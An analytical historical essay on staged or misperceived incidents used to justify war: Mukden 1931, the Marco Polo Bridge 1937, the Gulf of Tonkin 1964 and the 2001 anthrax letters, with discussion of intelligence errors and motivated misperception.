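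On 21 September a Japanese brigade of 4,000 men marched into Manchuria from Korea without the emperor's permission, which the rules required. The cabinet, including ministers who had not wanted the operation, agreed the next day to pay for the move, and the emperor approved it later.

In the threshold model, *p* is the chance that China was guilty. Itagaki and Ishiwara knew it was zero, but they expected so much from the policy itself that this made no difference to them. They staged the explosion to raise other people's estimates of *p*, including those of the Japanese cabinet and public. They did not need the ministers to believe the story for long. Once the army was advancing with the newspapers' support, a minister who doubted the story would have had to accuse Japanese officers of treachery in public and then make them obey.

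Tokyo's civilians had been deceived about the operation, but they then helped deceive others. Shidehara's ministry repeated the army's version abroad, although he had heard the rumours himself. A cable of 23 September, printed in a New Zealand newspaper under the heading *Manchurian Dispute*, blamed 300 to 400 Chinese soldiers under their officers' command.

American diplomats became suspicious within days. The first telegram that Nelson Johnson, the American minister in China, relayed from the consulate in Mukden (*The Minister in China (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*) only repeated the Japanese claim that 400 Chinese troops had cut the line. In a second telegram that Johnson forwarded, Vice-Consul Lynch wrote that the Japanese consulate had told him at 5 p.m. on the 18th that the danger of immediate trouble had practically passed. He thought its staff had been taken completely by surprise.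 By 20 September, according to the State Department's *List of Papers* for that year, he no longer believed the story of the explosion and doubted that the Japanese consuls did. Two days later Johnson (1931) concluded that the occupation was an act of aggression.

### The Lytton Commission

China appealed to the League of Nations. A quick inquiry might have found witnesses before the army had agreed on its account, but Tokyo did not want one. Neville (1931), in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, reported on 28 September that Shidehara was unlikely to accept an outside investigation and that Japan preferred to deal directly with China. Japan changed its position once its army was in northern Manchuria, and its representative proposed an inquiry on 21 November, as the commission recorded in the introduction to its report.

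The League's Council agreed on 10 December 1931 to send a commission to study on the spot any circumstances that threatened peace between China and Japan. Its five members, led by the British peer Lord Lytton, reached Tokyo at the end of February 1932, when Japanese troops already held Manchuria. In his *Spectator* article *Manchuria*, Lytton (1932) called the commission's instructions "rather ironical" in view of what it found. The commissioners signed their report on 4 September. Japan formally recognised Manchukuo eleven days later, before the League had published the report.

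The commissioners interviewed foreigners who had been in Mukden at the time and set out the Chinese and Japanese accounts side by side. They concluded that there had been an explosion on or near the line, that any damage was too slight to justify military action, and that Japan's operations that night were not legitimate self-defence. They did not say who had set the charge. According to a newspaper summary headed *Manchurian Dispute*, they also did not exclude the hypothesis that officers on the spot "might have thought they were acting in self-defence". They were firmer in concluding that Manchukuo depended on Japanese troops and officials and that no genuine independence movement had produced it.

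The Lytton Commission allowed that the Japanese officers may have thought they were acting in self-defence. This was wrong about Colonel Itagaki, one of the planners, but may well have been right about many of the men who attacked the barracks. A lieutenant who hears an explosion and is ordered to fire has little reason to suspect his own colonel. The commission could judge the operation by what the army did, but it could not know what the planners intended without their papers or testimony. Lytton later insisted that his colleagues had not found Japan "guilty", because they had been more like witnesses than judges.

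The Japanese Government (1932) replied that the commission had misconstrued the army's motives. On 24 February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report based on the commission's findings by 42 votes to one, with Siam abstaining. It recommended that Japanese troops withdraw to the railway zone and that Manchuria have self-government under Chinese sovereignty. The Japanese delegation walked out, and in March Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League. Its army had meanwhile invaded the neighbouring province of Jehol.

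The inquiry helped League members refuse to recognise Manchukuo by giving them an agreed account of the facts, and very few states ever recognised it. But the inquiry could not remove the Japanese army from Manchuria, and it came too late for the Japanese politicians who might have used it. Wakatsuki's cabinet resigned on 11 December 1931, the day after the Council voted for the commission, and naval officers murdered his successor the following May. Even in September 1931 an outside finding might not have been enough, since Shidehara already had Hayashi's warnings and could not make the army obey.

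### The participants' accounts

Rumours of a plot circulated in Japan from the start, and about a year after the explosion the emperor asked whether they were true. Proof came after Japan's defeat, when a former general, Tanaka Ryukichi, named five planners at the Tokyo trial, including Itagaki and Ishiwara. *Kanji Ishihara (Ishiwara)*, a prosecution memorandum (Maxon, 1946), listed four more people who had named Ishiwara, but the prosecutors never indicted him. The judges also heard that Hashimoto Kingoro, a General Staff officer, and other participants had admitted at various times that the plot was meant to provide an excuse for occupying Manchuria. They heard that another officer had smiled and said yes when a friend asked whether he had achieved what he was planning there.

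Much of this was hearsay, given at a trial that the victors ran. The account became far more convincing in 1956, when Hanaya, the major who had drawn his sword, described the planning in a Japanese magazine. He wrote that Lieutenant Kawamoto, who had supposedly discovered the damage, had set the charge himself.

Historians still disagree about how far senior officers in Tokyo were involved. The tribunal called Tatekawa the leader in Tokyo, while the historian Sadako Ogata stressed the initiative of officers in Manchuria. A Library of Congress catalogue entry still repeats the false version, attributing the explosion to "anti-Japanese activists", although it calls the incident a pretext.

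### The Marco Polo Bridge, 1937

On the night of 7 July 1937 a Japanese company was on manoeuvres near the Marco Polo Bridge, outside Beijing, where Japan kept a garrison under an old treaty. At 10.40 p.m. its men heard shots from the direction of the Chinese lines, and at roll call one private was missing. He soon turned up, but Japanese officers were already making demands of the Chinese in the nearby town. After more shots at about 3 a.m., the Japanese advanced, the Chinese opened fire, and by 5.30 a.m. the two sides were fighting.

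Nobody has established who fired the first shots at the Marco Polo Bridge. Xinhua, China's state news agency, recently quoted the Japanese historian Atsushi Koketsu as saying that Japanese forces staged the incident. Many historians have treated it as a second Mukden, a view that James Crowley questioned in *A Reconsideration of the Marco Polo Bridge Incident*. In October 1937 the League of Nations (1937) called the two sides' accounts contradictory and did not try to reconcile them. The case that Japanese forces staged the incident is much weaker than it is for Mukden, mainly because the Japanese high command at first tried to stop the fighting.

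Iwatani's *From Marco Polo Bridge to Shanghai*, which draws on Japanese and Chinese archives, gives a day-by-day account of how it failed. Ishiwara, now a major general in charge of operations at the General Staff in Tokyo, wanted to save Japan's resources for a war with the Soviet Union. On 8 July the General Staff ordered the garrison not to widen the conflict. Local commanders agreed a ceasefire on the 9th, signed a formal one on the 11th and settled detailed terms on the 19th. Each time the Japanese army put off sending divisions from home.

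After the first reports, the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek, thought that Japan had planned the clash, and on 9 July he ordered troops north to show that he would fight. Their movement strengthened the Japanese officers who wanted to strike China and made Ishiwara think he had to mobilise as a precaution. Chiang did not learn the terms of the 11 July truce until 23 July, because his commander in the north had not told him. He also mistook Japanese supply units for mechanised troops and expected a major attack within a week. After Chinese soldiers fired on Japanese troops on 25 and 26 July, the Japanese garrison issued an ultimatum. Full-scale war had spread to Shanghai by mid-August.

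Mukden helps explain why the truces failed. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, it had raised μ, the prior probability an observer assigns to the rival being hostile. A Chinese leader who remembered 1931 had good reason to read unexplained shots as the start of another plot, even if this time there was none. Japan's army had since given him more reason for suspicion. The IMTFE judges noted that in a 1935 dispute over a minor incident, the army had demanded that Chinese troops withdraw from a whole area, a demand largely unconnected with the incident.

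The five tests give these results:

| Test | Mukden: the plotters | Mukden: the cabinet | Marco Polo Bridge: Japan's high command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | A plan to seize Manchuria | Negotiation with China | Army ambitions in North China, but no plan for a general war |
| Evidence at the time | They knew China had not attacked | Minami's report, against warnings of a plot | Real shots from an unknown hand |
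| Treatment of doubts | Diverted the envoy and threatened a consul | Repeated the army's story abroad | Split between officers for and against expansion |
| Effect of correction | None | Tried to limit the advance, then paid for it | Truces delayed reinforcements but did not hold |
| Policy without the incident | Probably, at a later date | No | Uncertain, though another clash was likely |

The plotters' answers all point to pretext. The cabinet's fit neither pretext nor honest misperception well. Its ministers had not wanted the occupation or invented the attack, but they had enough warning to doubt that it was genuine and accepted the results anyway. In 1937 the high command was genuinely uncertain at first and acted with some restraint. Officers who wanted to break Chinese resistance in the north then used the clash as an opportunity, and many of them sincerely expected China to give way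 if Japan was firm.

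## The Gulf of Tonkin incident, 1964

On 4 August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported an attack, although there were no enemy boats near them. Unlike the officers who blew up the railway at Mukden, the crews believed they had been attacked. Their report passed to intelligence analysts and then to the White House, and people at each stage had different information and different reasons to believe it. On 5 August American aircraft bombed North Vietnam, and on 7 August Congress gave President Lyndon Johnson authority to use force in South-East Asia.

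### Raids and patrols

In January 1964 the Johnson administration approved Operation Plan 34A, a secret programme of raids meant to make North Vietnam stop supporting the communist insurgency in the South. American officers planned the raids and supplied fast boats, while South Vietnamese commandos and foreign crews carried out the raids. In March, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought the programme was too limited to achieve much.

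The US Navy was also sending destroyers along the coast on what it called Desoto patrols. Each ship carried a van of radio operators who listened to North Vietnamese communications, and the patrols asserted a right to sail in international waters. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* gives the fullest account of what these operators and others overheard. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, wrote it for a classified journal in 2001. The NSA released it in late 2005. He found that the raids and patrols had separate commanders and that Washington never considered that North Vietnam might connect them.

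On the night of 30 July raiders fired on the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. The destroyer USS Maddox, carrying the patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, was soon sailing near Hon Me. By 1 August North Vietnamese boats were tracking it and calling it "the enemy". That night American operators intercepted a message saying that the North Vietnamese navy had decided to fight the enemy, and Herrick took the ship out to sea. He returned on 2 August.

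### The attack of 2 August

North Vietnam's navy did attack the destroyer Maddox on the afternoon of 2 August, but its orders were confused. Its base at Port Wallut sent three torpedo boats after the ship, while headquarters in Haiphong told them not to fight by day. The Maddox fired first, with three warning shots at about 3.05 p.m., although the administration later insisted that the boats had. The torpedoes missed, and one bullet hit the ship. Shells from the Maddox and aircraft from the carrier Ticonderoga damaged the boats, and four sailors died on one of them. According to messages in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Formerly Classified Documents from 2 Aug 4 Aug 1964*, the pilots could fire only if the boats attacked the Maddox, and a second flight had orders not to chase them.

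Johnson told his aides to play the incident down. He sent a protest that threatened "grave consequences" if it happened again, but he ordered no reprisal. McNamara thought a local commander might have miscalculated or acted on impulse. According to the advocacy group Historians Against the War, a general who headed Hanoi's military history institute confirmed in 1997 that the attack had been a local commander's initiative.

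The patrol continued with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) describes how little thought went into this decision. A lieutenant commander on duty at the Defense Intelligence Agency drafted the order before he briefed Johnson, who approved it at once. The admirals in the Pacific, who feared that the communists would take a withdrawal for weakness, had already given the same order. But Herrick warned that North Vietnam now considered itself at war with the United States, and that the patrols would be safe only with a cruiser and constant air cover.

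The raids also continued. Boats shelled a radar station at Vinh Son on the night of 3 August, and another raiding party was moving up the coast on the evening of the 4th. McNamara did not mention the later raid when he testified to senators in 1968.

### The night of 4 August

At 6.15 p.m. in the gulf, eleven hours ahead of Washington, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam warned that North Vietnam might be planning an operation against the patrol that night. It sent the warning as a Critic, the most urgent kind of intelligence message. A second message named three boats that had orders to "make ready for military operations". Herrick was already heading out to sea, and within an hour he reported that an attack was imminent.

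The night was dark and stormy, with low cloud and waves of up to six feet. The Maddox's long-range air-search radar and the Turner Joy's fire-control radar were not working. From about 8 p.m. the ships' other radars picked up contacts that vanished after a few sweeps, and then others appeared elsewhere. At 9.34 one appeared 9,800 yards away, closing at nearly 40 knots. It seemed to turn away at 6,200 yards, and officers on the Maddox took the turn for a torpedo launch, although North Vietnamese tactics called for firing from within 1,000 yards. The destroyers opened fire at about 9.40.

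Over the next two hours the Maddox's sonar operators reported more than twenty torpedoes. The Turner Joy's sonar detected none. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that the sonar was picking up the noise of the ships' own propellers, reflected from the rudders as the ships swerved to avoid the reported torpedoes. The officer directing the Maddox's main guns never had a firm target, and thought he was aiming at high waves. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a private association, the two ships fired 372 shells. Their crews claimed to have sunk two boats.

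Commander James Stockdale, a pilot from the Ticonderoga, flew low over the destroyers for more than 90 minutes and saw no boats, wakes or gunfire except the Americans' own. A few sailors thought they had seen a torpedo track, a searchlight or cockpit lights.

Soon after the shooting stopped, Herrick reported that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, said that nobody on the Maddox had seen a boat, and advised a complete evaluation before any further action. In a later message he said he was certain that the original ambush was real, but could not estimate how many boats took part.

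### An afternoon in Washington

Officials in Washington began planning a reprisal before the destroyers had fired a shot. According to a Defense Department timeline, Johnson learned of a second attack at 9.12 a.m., nearly an hour and a half before the firing began. In the department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August*, General David Burchinal of the Joint Staff told the Pacific command at 10.04 that he was looking at targets in case the boats "do, in fact, make this attack". By 10.59 he and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, were discussing islands, naval bases and fuel stores as possible targets.

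Johnson had lunch at one o'clock with McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy and others, and they decided to retaliate. Herrick's message expressing doubt about the attack reached Washington at 1.27. Just after four, McNamara telephoned Sharp and asked whether there might have been no attack. Sharp conceded a "slight possibility" and recommended holding the strike until they knew more. McNamara let the preparations continue but said he would wait for Sharp's word.

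The NSA had meanwhile sent out a translation of an intercepted message in which North Vietnamese forces seemed to report shooting down two aircraft and losing two ships. At 5.23 Sharp told Burchinal that the message "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then relied on five grounds for believing that the attack had happened. Two were sailors' sightings of a searchlight and of cockpit lights. Two others came from the intercepted message, and the fifth was Sharp's judgement, which now rested largely on the same message.

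The National Security Council met at 6.15 p.m. According to the State Department's *Summary Notes of the 538th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Carl Rowan, who ran the government's overseas information service, asked whether they knew for a fact that the attack had taken place. "We will know definitely in the morning," McNamara replied, adding that so far only highly classified information confirmed it. The notes don't mention anyone proposing to wait. Johnson announced the reprisal on television at 11.36 p.m., just after the first aircraft took off. The aircraft hit naval bases and an oil depot at Vinh. The United States lost two planes, and one pilot was killed and another captured.

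On 7 August the House passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution by 416 votes to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 2. It backed whatever measures the president thought necessary to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression, and it allowed him to use force to help allied states in the region.

### How the intercepts went wrong

Hanyok used 122 relevant intelligence reports, while the agency's official account had relied on 15. He concluded that North Vietnam's navy spent the night of 4 August trying to salvage two of the torpedo boats damaged on 2 August.

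The Phu Bai warning was an interpretation of an intercepted order, though Herrick could not have known that. The order named no target and was only the first part of a longer message. The Vietnamese phrase that the Marines took to mean "military operations", *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or a voyage. A US Navy listening post at San Miguel in the Philippines read the same order as an instruction to refuel a damaged boat. It gave its report a much lower priority and sent it two hours after the destroyers had stopped firing. At 9.40 p.m., as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that the torpedo boat named in its warning was about to be towed to port. Hanyok argues that the NSA should then have corrected the warning.

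San Miguel had translated part of the message that convinced Sharp as "we sacrificed two comrades", but the NSA's version referred to two ships. The NSA had also combined two messages with separate file numbers. The first probably concerned the deaths of 2 August. The North Vietnamese had logged it for sending barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, and somebody had to write, encode and relay it before that, so it could hardly be a report on a battle still in progress. The second described aircraft falling into the sea, but its writer had probably seen flares or illuminating shells from the American side.

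On 2 August American operators had followed the attack by intercepting orders from shore and position reports. On 4 August they heard no orders to attack. They had picked up North Vietnamese radar in the morning and early afternoon but detected none during the supposed battle. The last accurate position Haiphong sent out for the American ships was from mid-afternoon, and a later one was wrong by some 80 nautical miles.

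The NSA's summaries of 5 and 6 August still described an attack. With the original boats ruled out, the first summary suggested that others had come from a southern base. Hanyok calculates that they would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58 per cent above their top speed, and calls the suggestion "a vain attempt to cover the problem". Several fragments changed their meaning on the way into the case for an attack:

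| Message | What the fuller record shows | How it appeared in the case for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Order to three boats, 4 August | Refuelling and towing of damaged boats | Preparations to attack the destroyers |
| Report of losses, 4 August | Two men dead, probably on 2 August | Two ships lost on 4 August |
| Instruction naming a boat commander, Khoai, 5 August | What to do when he met the enemy | "Khoai had met the enemy" |
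| Merchant ship's report, 3 August | Two propeller planes, probably American, approaching the merchant ship | Two bombers shadowing the destroyers |

In October 1964 the NSA compiled a chronology of the incident. It used six of the 59 intelligence reports bearing on the supposed attack, and all six seemed to show hostile intent. For years afterwards the agency used this chronology to answer congressional inquiries.

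Newspapers reported in 2005 that, according to Hanyok, NSA officers had covered up a mistake, but his study is more cautious about motive. He wrote that the summaries were "deliberately skewed", but he found no document ordering this and no forged intercepts. He judged that the claim of White House pressure for a particular answer "simply cannot be supported", since those involved firmly denied it. Fatigue and inexperience among the linguists might explain the first errors, but not a selection of evidence that continued into October. He thought the staff believed the attack had happened, wanted to support the Navy and explained away whatever did not fit. One linguist recalled that deciding whether the message about losses belonged to 2 or 4 August came down to a mental coin toss.

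### Giles's rebuttal and Hanyok's reply

Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, replied in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), dated 5 December. He accepted that there had been no attack but disputed the charge that the agency had skewed or withheld intelligence. Hanyok (2006) answered him point by point in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, which quotes the subtitle of Giles's rebuttal. SIGINT is short for signals intelligence.

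Giles argued that the Marines had been prudent to assume a threat two days after a real attack, which is hard to fault. He also said that the NSA had sent all its intercepts to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Joint Chiefs and others, and that officials there preferred to do their own analysis. Johnson even knew of the doubt over "comrades" and "ships", and mentioned it in his memoirs. Hanyok replied that there was no real ambiguity, because the Vietnamese words *dong chi* (comrade) and *tau* (boat) are quite different. Somebody had told the president that "comrades" could mean boats, but checking the original text would have settled the question.

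According to Giles, the October chronology was an internal history with ten recipients. Hanyok cites a memorandum of 31 August 1964 that proposed a joint study by the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and his argument about the chronology's purpose is stronger. But the chronology was finished in October and cannot have misled anyone in August, so the early summaries matter more. Giles maintained that the NSA consistently treated the intercepts as inconclusive from 5 August. That is very hard to reconcile with the agency's summary of 6 August, which says that they "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought a planned action.

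The Vietnamese text of the message about losses has disappeared, along with San Miguel's full translation, and the two men also disagreed about why. Giles suggested that the agency had destroyed them routinely, as it did most raw intercepts. Hanyok answered that these were numbered reports, which the agency kept, and that no others from the incident were missing. Without the missing papers, nobody can say how "comrades" became "ships", or whether the change was careless or deliberate.

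Giles argued that the strike had rested mainly on the sailors' accounts, and quoted McNamara as telling the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok found that Senator Stuart Symington had said those words and McNamara had agreed. McNamara did say he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts, but the telephone record suggests otherwise, since he was ready to wait for better evidence until Sharp told him about the translation.

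Hanyok called the selection only "most likely deliberate" and conceded that some items on his list might be coincidences. His case depends on how many errors pointed the same way, a pattern Giles did not explain.

### What the White House wanted and knew

Planning for a wider war had begun months earlier. By June 1964 officials had a list of some 94 bombing targets in North Vietnam. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, had also drafted a resolution that would let the president send forces to any South-East Asian country under communist threat. Johnson put the resolution aside in mid-June. He was running for election as a moderate against the hawkish Republican Barry Goldwater, and asking for war powers would have undermined that image.

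After 4 August the same resolution was much less risky. Johnson could answer an attack with a limited strike, look firm but restrained, and ask Congress to support him. Officials revived the text, and Rusk read a version to the National Security Council that evening. When it passed, Johnson laughed and said it was like a grandmother's nightshirt because it covered everything.

Johnson and McNamara knew that what they told Congress about the provocation was untrue. On 3 August McNamara told the president that the island raids had "undoubtedly" led North Vietnam to connect them with the destroyer. On 4 August John McCone, the CIA director, told the National Security Council that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively" to those raids. The draft that Rusk read at the same meeting called the attacks on American ships "unprovoked". On 6 August McNamara told senators that the US Navy was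 unaware of any South Vietnamese actions, "if there were any". Yet the Navy had told both destroyers to avoid the area of the raid on 3 August.

It is much less clear whether they also knew that the second attack had not happened. On the afternoon of 6 August the NSA heard that McNamara found its latest summary "insufficient for his purposes", and it asked its stations for everything they had. The operators on the Maddox answered at about 2.15 a.m. Washington time on 7 August that they had nothing to prove an attack. Congress voted later that day. Hanyok does not say whether McNamara saw the answer before the vote, and nothing else in the record settles it.

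Johnson later joked that the sailors had been "shooting at flying fish". Hanyok dates the remark to a few days after the incident, which would mean Johnson had doubts around the time he signed the resolution. NSA's in-house history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, places it years later, in which case it would show only hindsight.

Officials who had doubts mostly kept them to themselves. Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, recalled that everyone knew Johnson disliked uncertainty. A leader's wishes shape intelligence in this way, which leaves no written record, more often than through an order to produce a given answer.

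### Error, motive and pretext

| Test | The ships | The NSA | The White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | None | None, but a warning to defend | Target list and draft resolution |
| Evidence at the time | A warning, bad radar and a real attack two days before | Field reports contradicted the warning the same night | A convincing but false translation, against Herrick's doubts |
| Treatment of doubts | Herrick reported them within hours | Left contrary reports out of its summaries | Asked about them, but told Congress the case was clear |
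| Effect of correction | Herrick asked for a full evaluation first | Kept to the attack in its October chronology | Defended the attack in public for years |
| Policy without the incident | No reprisal | Not applicable | No strike that week; a wider war probably later |

The ships' crews made an honest mistake. They had come under real fire on Sunday and received an official warning on Tuesday, so they had good reason to read a bad radar picture as an attack. They corrected themselves quickly, though not completely.

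The NSA's mistakes began in the same way, but by the early hours of 5 August its staff had reports that invalidated the original warning. If they believed the attack had happened, as Hanyok thinks, "motivated misperception" seems the best description of what followed. They apparently wanted to support the Navy and stand by their own reports, and there is no sign that they wanted a war.

The White House's decisions on the air strike and the resolution need to be judged separately. The NSA history says there was "no dissembling" about the strike and that Johnson was sure he was right. Two facts support this. Johnson had not retaliated for the genuine attack on 2 August, which a president looking only for an excuse would hardly have let pass. McNamara also held the final order until he had Sharp's assessment, so he cared whether the report was true. But McNamara asked for very little proof.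 When he promised certainty "in the morning", dawn was about to break in the gulf. The aircraft took off some five hours later, and he did not delay the strike for the daylight search that Herrick had proposed.

Six weeks later the government did wait. On 18 September two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and their crews claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs prepared another reprisal but also ordered a search, which found neither wreckage nor oil, and Johnson took no action. Either a weaker motive or weaker evidence could explain the difference from August, since Johnson already had his resolution and his advisers had no intercepted message that seemed to confirm a battle.

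The resolution was closer to a pretext. Johnson's officials had drafted it before any destroyer came under fire, and it gave him powers that went far beyond protecting ships. They told Congress the attacks were unprovoked, though they knew otherwise. The U.S. Naval Institute article goes further and accuses McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence for the second attack. It relies partly on the mistaken claim that Hanyok found falsified intercepts. As Hanyok pointed out, the administration could have based its request on the real attack of 2 August, and the scandal of 1968 would have been much smaller. Its choice of the weaker incident suggests that its members believed the second attack had happened.

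Sailors, analysts and officials each treated the others' belief as independent confirmation. The Marines' warning led the sailors to expect torpedoes. The sailors' reports led the analysts to misdate an old message to that night, and officials in Washington then discounted Herrick's doubts because of the translation. Johnson's advisers already had a draft resolution, and they could use the reported attack to justify it without inventing anything or even knowing that the report was mistaken.

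After guerrillas attacked the American base at Pleiku in February 1965 and Johnson began sustained bombing of the North, McGeorge Bundy said that Pleikus were like streetcars, and that "If you miss one, another will come along." The NSA history remarks that he could have been talking about the Gulf of Tonkin, and concludes that something else would have served if the August report had never come. That may be true of the war as a whole, but it fits August 1964 less well. Johnson ordered no bombing after the real attack of 2 August, after guerrillas shelled the air base at Bien Hoa on 1 November, two days before the election, or after they bombed American officers' quarters in Saigon on Christmas Eve. Bundy was describing the government in February 1965, when it had already decided to bomb.

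## The anthrax letters of 2001 and the case against Iraq

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Unlike the second Gulf of Tonkin attack, which Captain Herrick had doubted, this one had certainly happened, but for years nobody could prove who was behind it. Some officials and commentators blamed Iraq within weeks. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) later traced the spores to a US Army laboratory in Maryland. By then American troops were occupying Iraq, and its supposed stocks of anthrax had been one of the stated reasons for the invasion.

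### The letters and the first clues

People catch anthrax from bacterial spores, and the disease is deadliest when the spores are inhaled. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the first letters were postmarked in New Jersey on 18 September and went to NBC News and the *New York Post*. Investigators believe that another went to a tabloid publisher in Florida, though they never found it. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle, the majority leader, and Patrick Leahy followed on 9 October. At least 22 people fell ill, half of them from inhaling spores. The five who died were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut.

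The evidence about who sent the letters was mixed. Each letter carried the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", which suggested an Islamist terrorist or someone posing as one. All five victims had the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated only once in nature, from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. Only fifteen American and three foreign laboratories were known to hold it, and Iraq's known weapons programme had used a different strain. The powder in the Senate letters was extremely pure and concentrated, so whoever made it had skill and equipment, which many people took as a sign that a state was involved.

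On 26 October the White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, told reporters that a microbiologist with a doctorate could have made the Senate powder in a small, well-equipped laboratory (The American Presidency Project, *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer*, 2001). He added that this did not rule out a state as the source and gave investigators no information about who had posted the letters.

### The bentonite reports

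That evening ABC News led its main bulletin with a report by Brian Ross that tests at Fort Detrick and elsewhere had found bentonite in the Daschle letter. Bentonite is a clay that can stop spores sticking together, and Ross called it a trademark of Saddam Hussein's biological weapons programme. He cited three well-placed sources at first and later at least four. Ross had first said the finding came from an initial test, but ABC's presenters dropped that caution over the next few days, as the journalist Glenn Greenwald described in *The unresolved story of ABC News' false Saddam-anthrax reports* (Salon, 2007).

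The White House denied the story from the start. CNN's *Fleischer Debunks Report that Anthrax is Iraqi in Origin* (2001) records Fleischer's explanation on 29 October that the Army's analysis had found no aluminium, which bentonite contains. On 1 November, six days after the claim first appeared, Ross himself reported that, according to the White House, further chemical analysis had ruled bentonite out. *The Weekly Standard*, a magazine that favoured war with Iraq, was still using the claim as an argument in April 2002.

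Greenwald concluded that somebody had invented the test result to frame Iraq. Ross gave a different account in 2008 to TVNewser, a website about television news. He said his sources were current and former government scientists who had helped analyse the letter. According to Ross, they had seen a brownish substance under the microscope and taken it for bentonite, then corrected themselves after the chemical tests.

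Ross's account is the more likely one, because other scientists made a similar mistake. The Armed Forces Institute of Pathology detected silicon and oxygen in the powder, and Peter Jahrling, a senior scientist at Fort Detrick, said publicly that someone had weaponised the spores. Sandia National Laboratories later used a finer microscope and found the silicon inside the spores, where it had collected as they grew. Jahrling withdrew his statement in 2008 and called it "an honest mistake". Even if the powder had contained bentonite, that would not have shown it came from Iraq, because companies mine the clay all over the world and sell it as cat litter. ABC has never said who supplied the claim linking bentonite to Iraq.

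The administration's spokesman repeatedly corrected ABC, which he would have had little reason to do if the administration had only wanted an excuse to attack Iraq. Some of his colleagues were much keener to blame Iraq. *Hubris*, a 2006 book by the journalists Michael Isikoff and David Corn, describes Wayne Downing, a White House counter-terrorism official, shouting "This is definitely Saddam!" and telephoning the news to Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary. Wolfowitz later told the reporter David Willman that he had assumed Iraq was behind the letters. In an interview for Time's *Was There an Anthrax Push into War With Iraq?*, Willman quoted Tom Ridge, then Bush's homeland security adviser, who remembered people at the White House being "absolutely certain" of it. Ridge called these "conclusions without facts".

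The best available sign that these men believed what they hinted in public is that they also said it in private. Wolfowitz and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had also signed a 1998 letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam, so their belief about the anthrax letters is a fairly clear case of motivated misperception. The belief was not absurd, since Iraq had admitted in 1995 to making anthrax, but the strain used in the letters should have made them doubt it.

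### From Iraq to Fort Detrick

The FBI and postal inspectors spent more than 600,000 working hours on the case. They examined governments with biological weapons programmes and looked for a link to al-Qaeda, the group behind the 11 September attacks, but found none. They also suspected an insider. By August 2002 the public knew they were interested in Steven Hatfill, who had studied viruses at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick until 1999. He had boasted of knowing how to weaponise anthrax, had commissioned a study of sending it by post and had obtained an antibiotic suitable for treating it just before each mailing.

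All of this had innocent explanations, and the government paid Hatfill $5.82 million in 2008 to settle his lawsuit. Willman told The Diane Rehm Show (2011) that the FBI, under heavy pressure to show results, had treated Hatfill as the main suspect for most of five years. The Department of Justice maintains that its agents kept pursuing other leads throughout. Either way, the investigators suspected the wrong culprit, as did those who blamed Iraq, but the investigators' mistake served no foreign policy goal.

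Investigators stopped suspecting Hatfill once genetic tests were good enough to narrow down the source of the spores. Spores of a single strain are almost identical, so scientists looked for rare differences. They grew bacteria from the letters on plates and identified mutations in a few unusual-looking colonies. They developed tests for four of the mutations and ran them on samples of Ames anthrax that the FBI had collected from laboratories. According to *NRC*, a news report by CIDRAP, a centre for infectious disease research, eight of 947 samples contained all four. Seven came from a flask at Fort Detrick labelled RMR-1029, to which Hatfill had never had access, and the eighth came from another laboratory whose stock apparently originated in that flask.

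Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines, had created the spores in RMR-1029 in 1997 and looked after them. Besides the flask, the Justice Department argued that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why, that he was one of the few people able to make such pure spores, and that the attacks had revived his vaccine programme, which had been close to failure. It also noted that the letters were posted in Princeton outside an office of a student sorority with which he admitted an obsession. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek charges, so no court ever tested the evidence. In February 2010 the department closed the case and declared that he had acted alone.

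At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, examined the bureau's science. Its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed the Ames strain and found no sign of genetic engineering or added dispersants. It concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the flask RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously tested. Laboratories had also prepared their samples inconsistently.

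The spores in the letters did not come straight from the flask. Someone must have grown a new batch, and the reviewers saw no scientific way to tell whether that took two or three days or several months, so Ivins's late nights are a less precise clue. The reviewers also asked for more study of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax, because some of the samples had shown inconsistent traces of Ames DNA. They took no view on anyone's guilt. The FBI replied that it had always relied on the whole investigation, not just the science.

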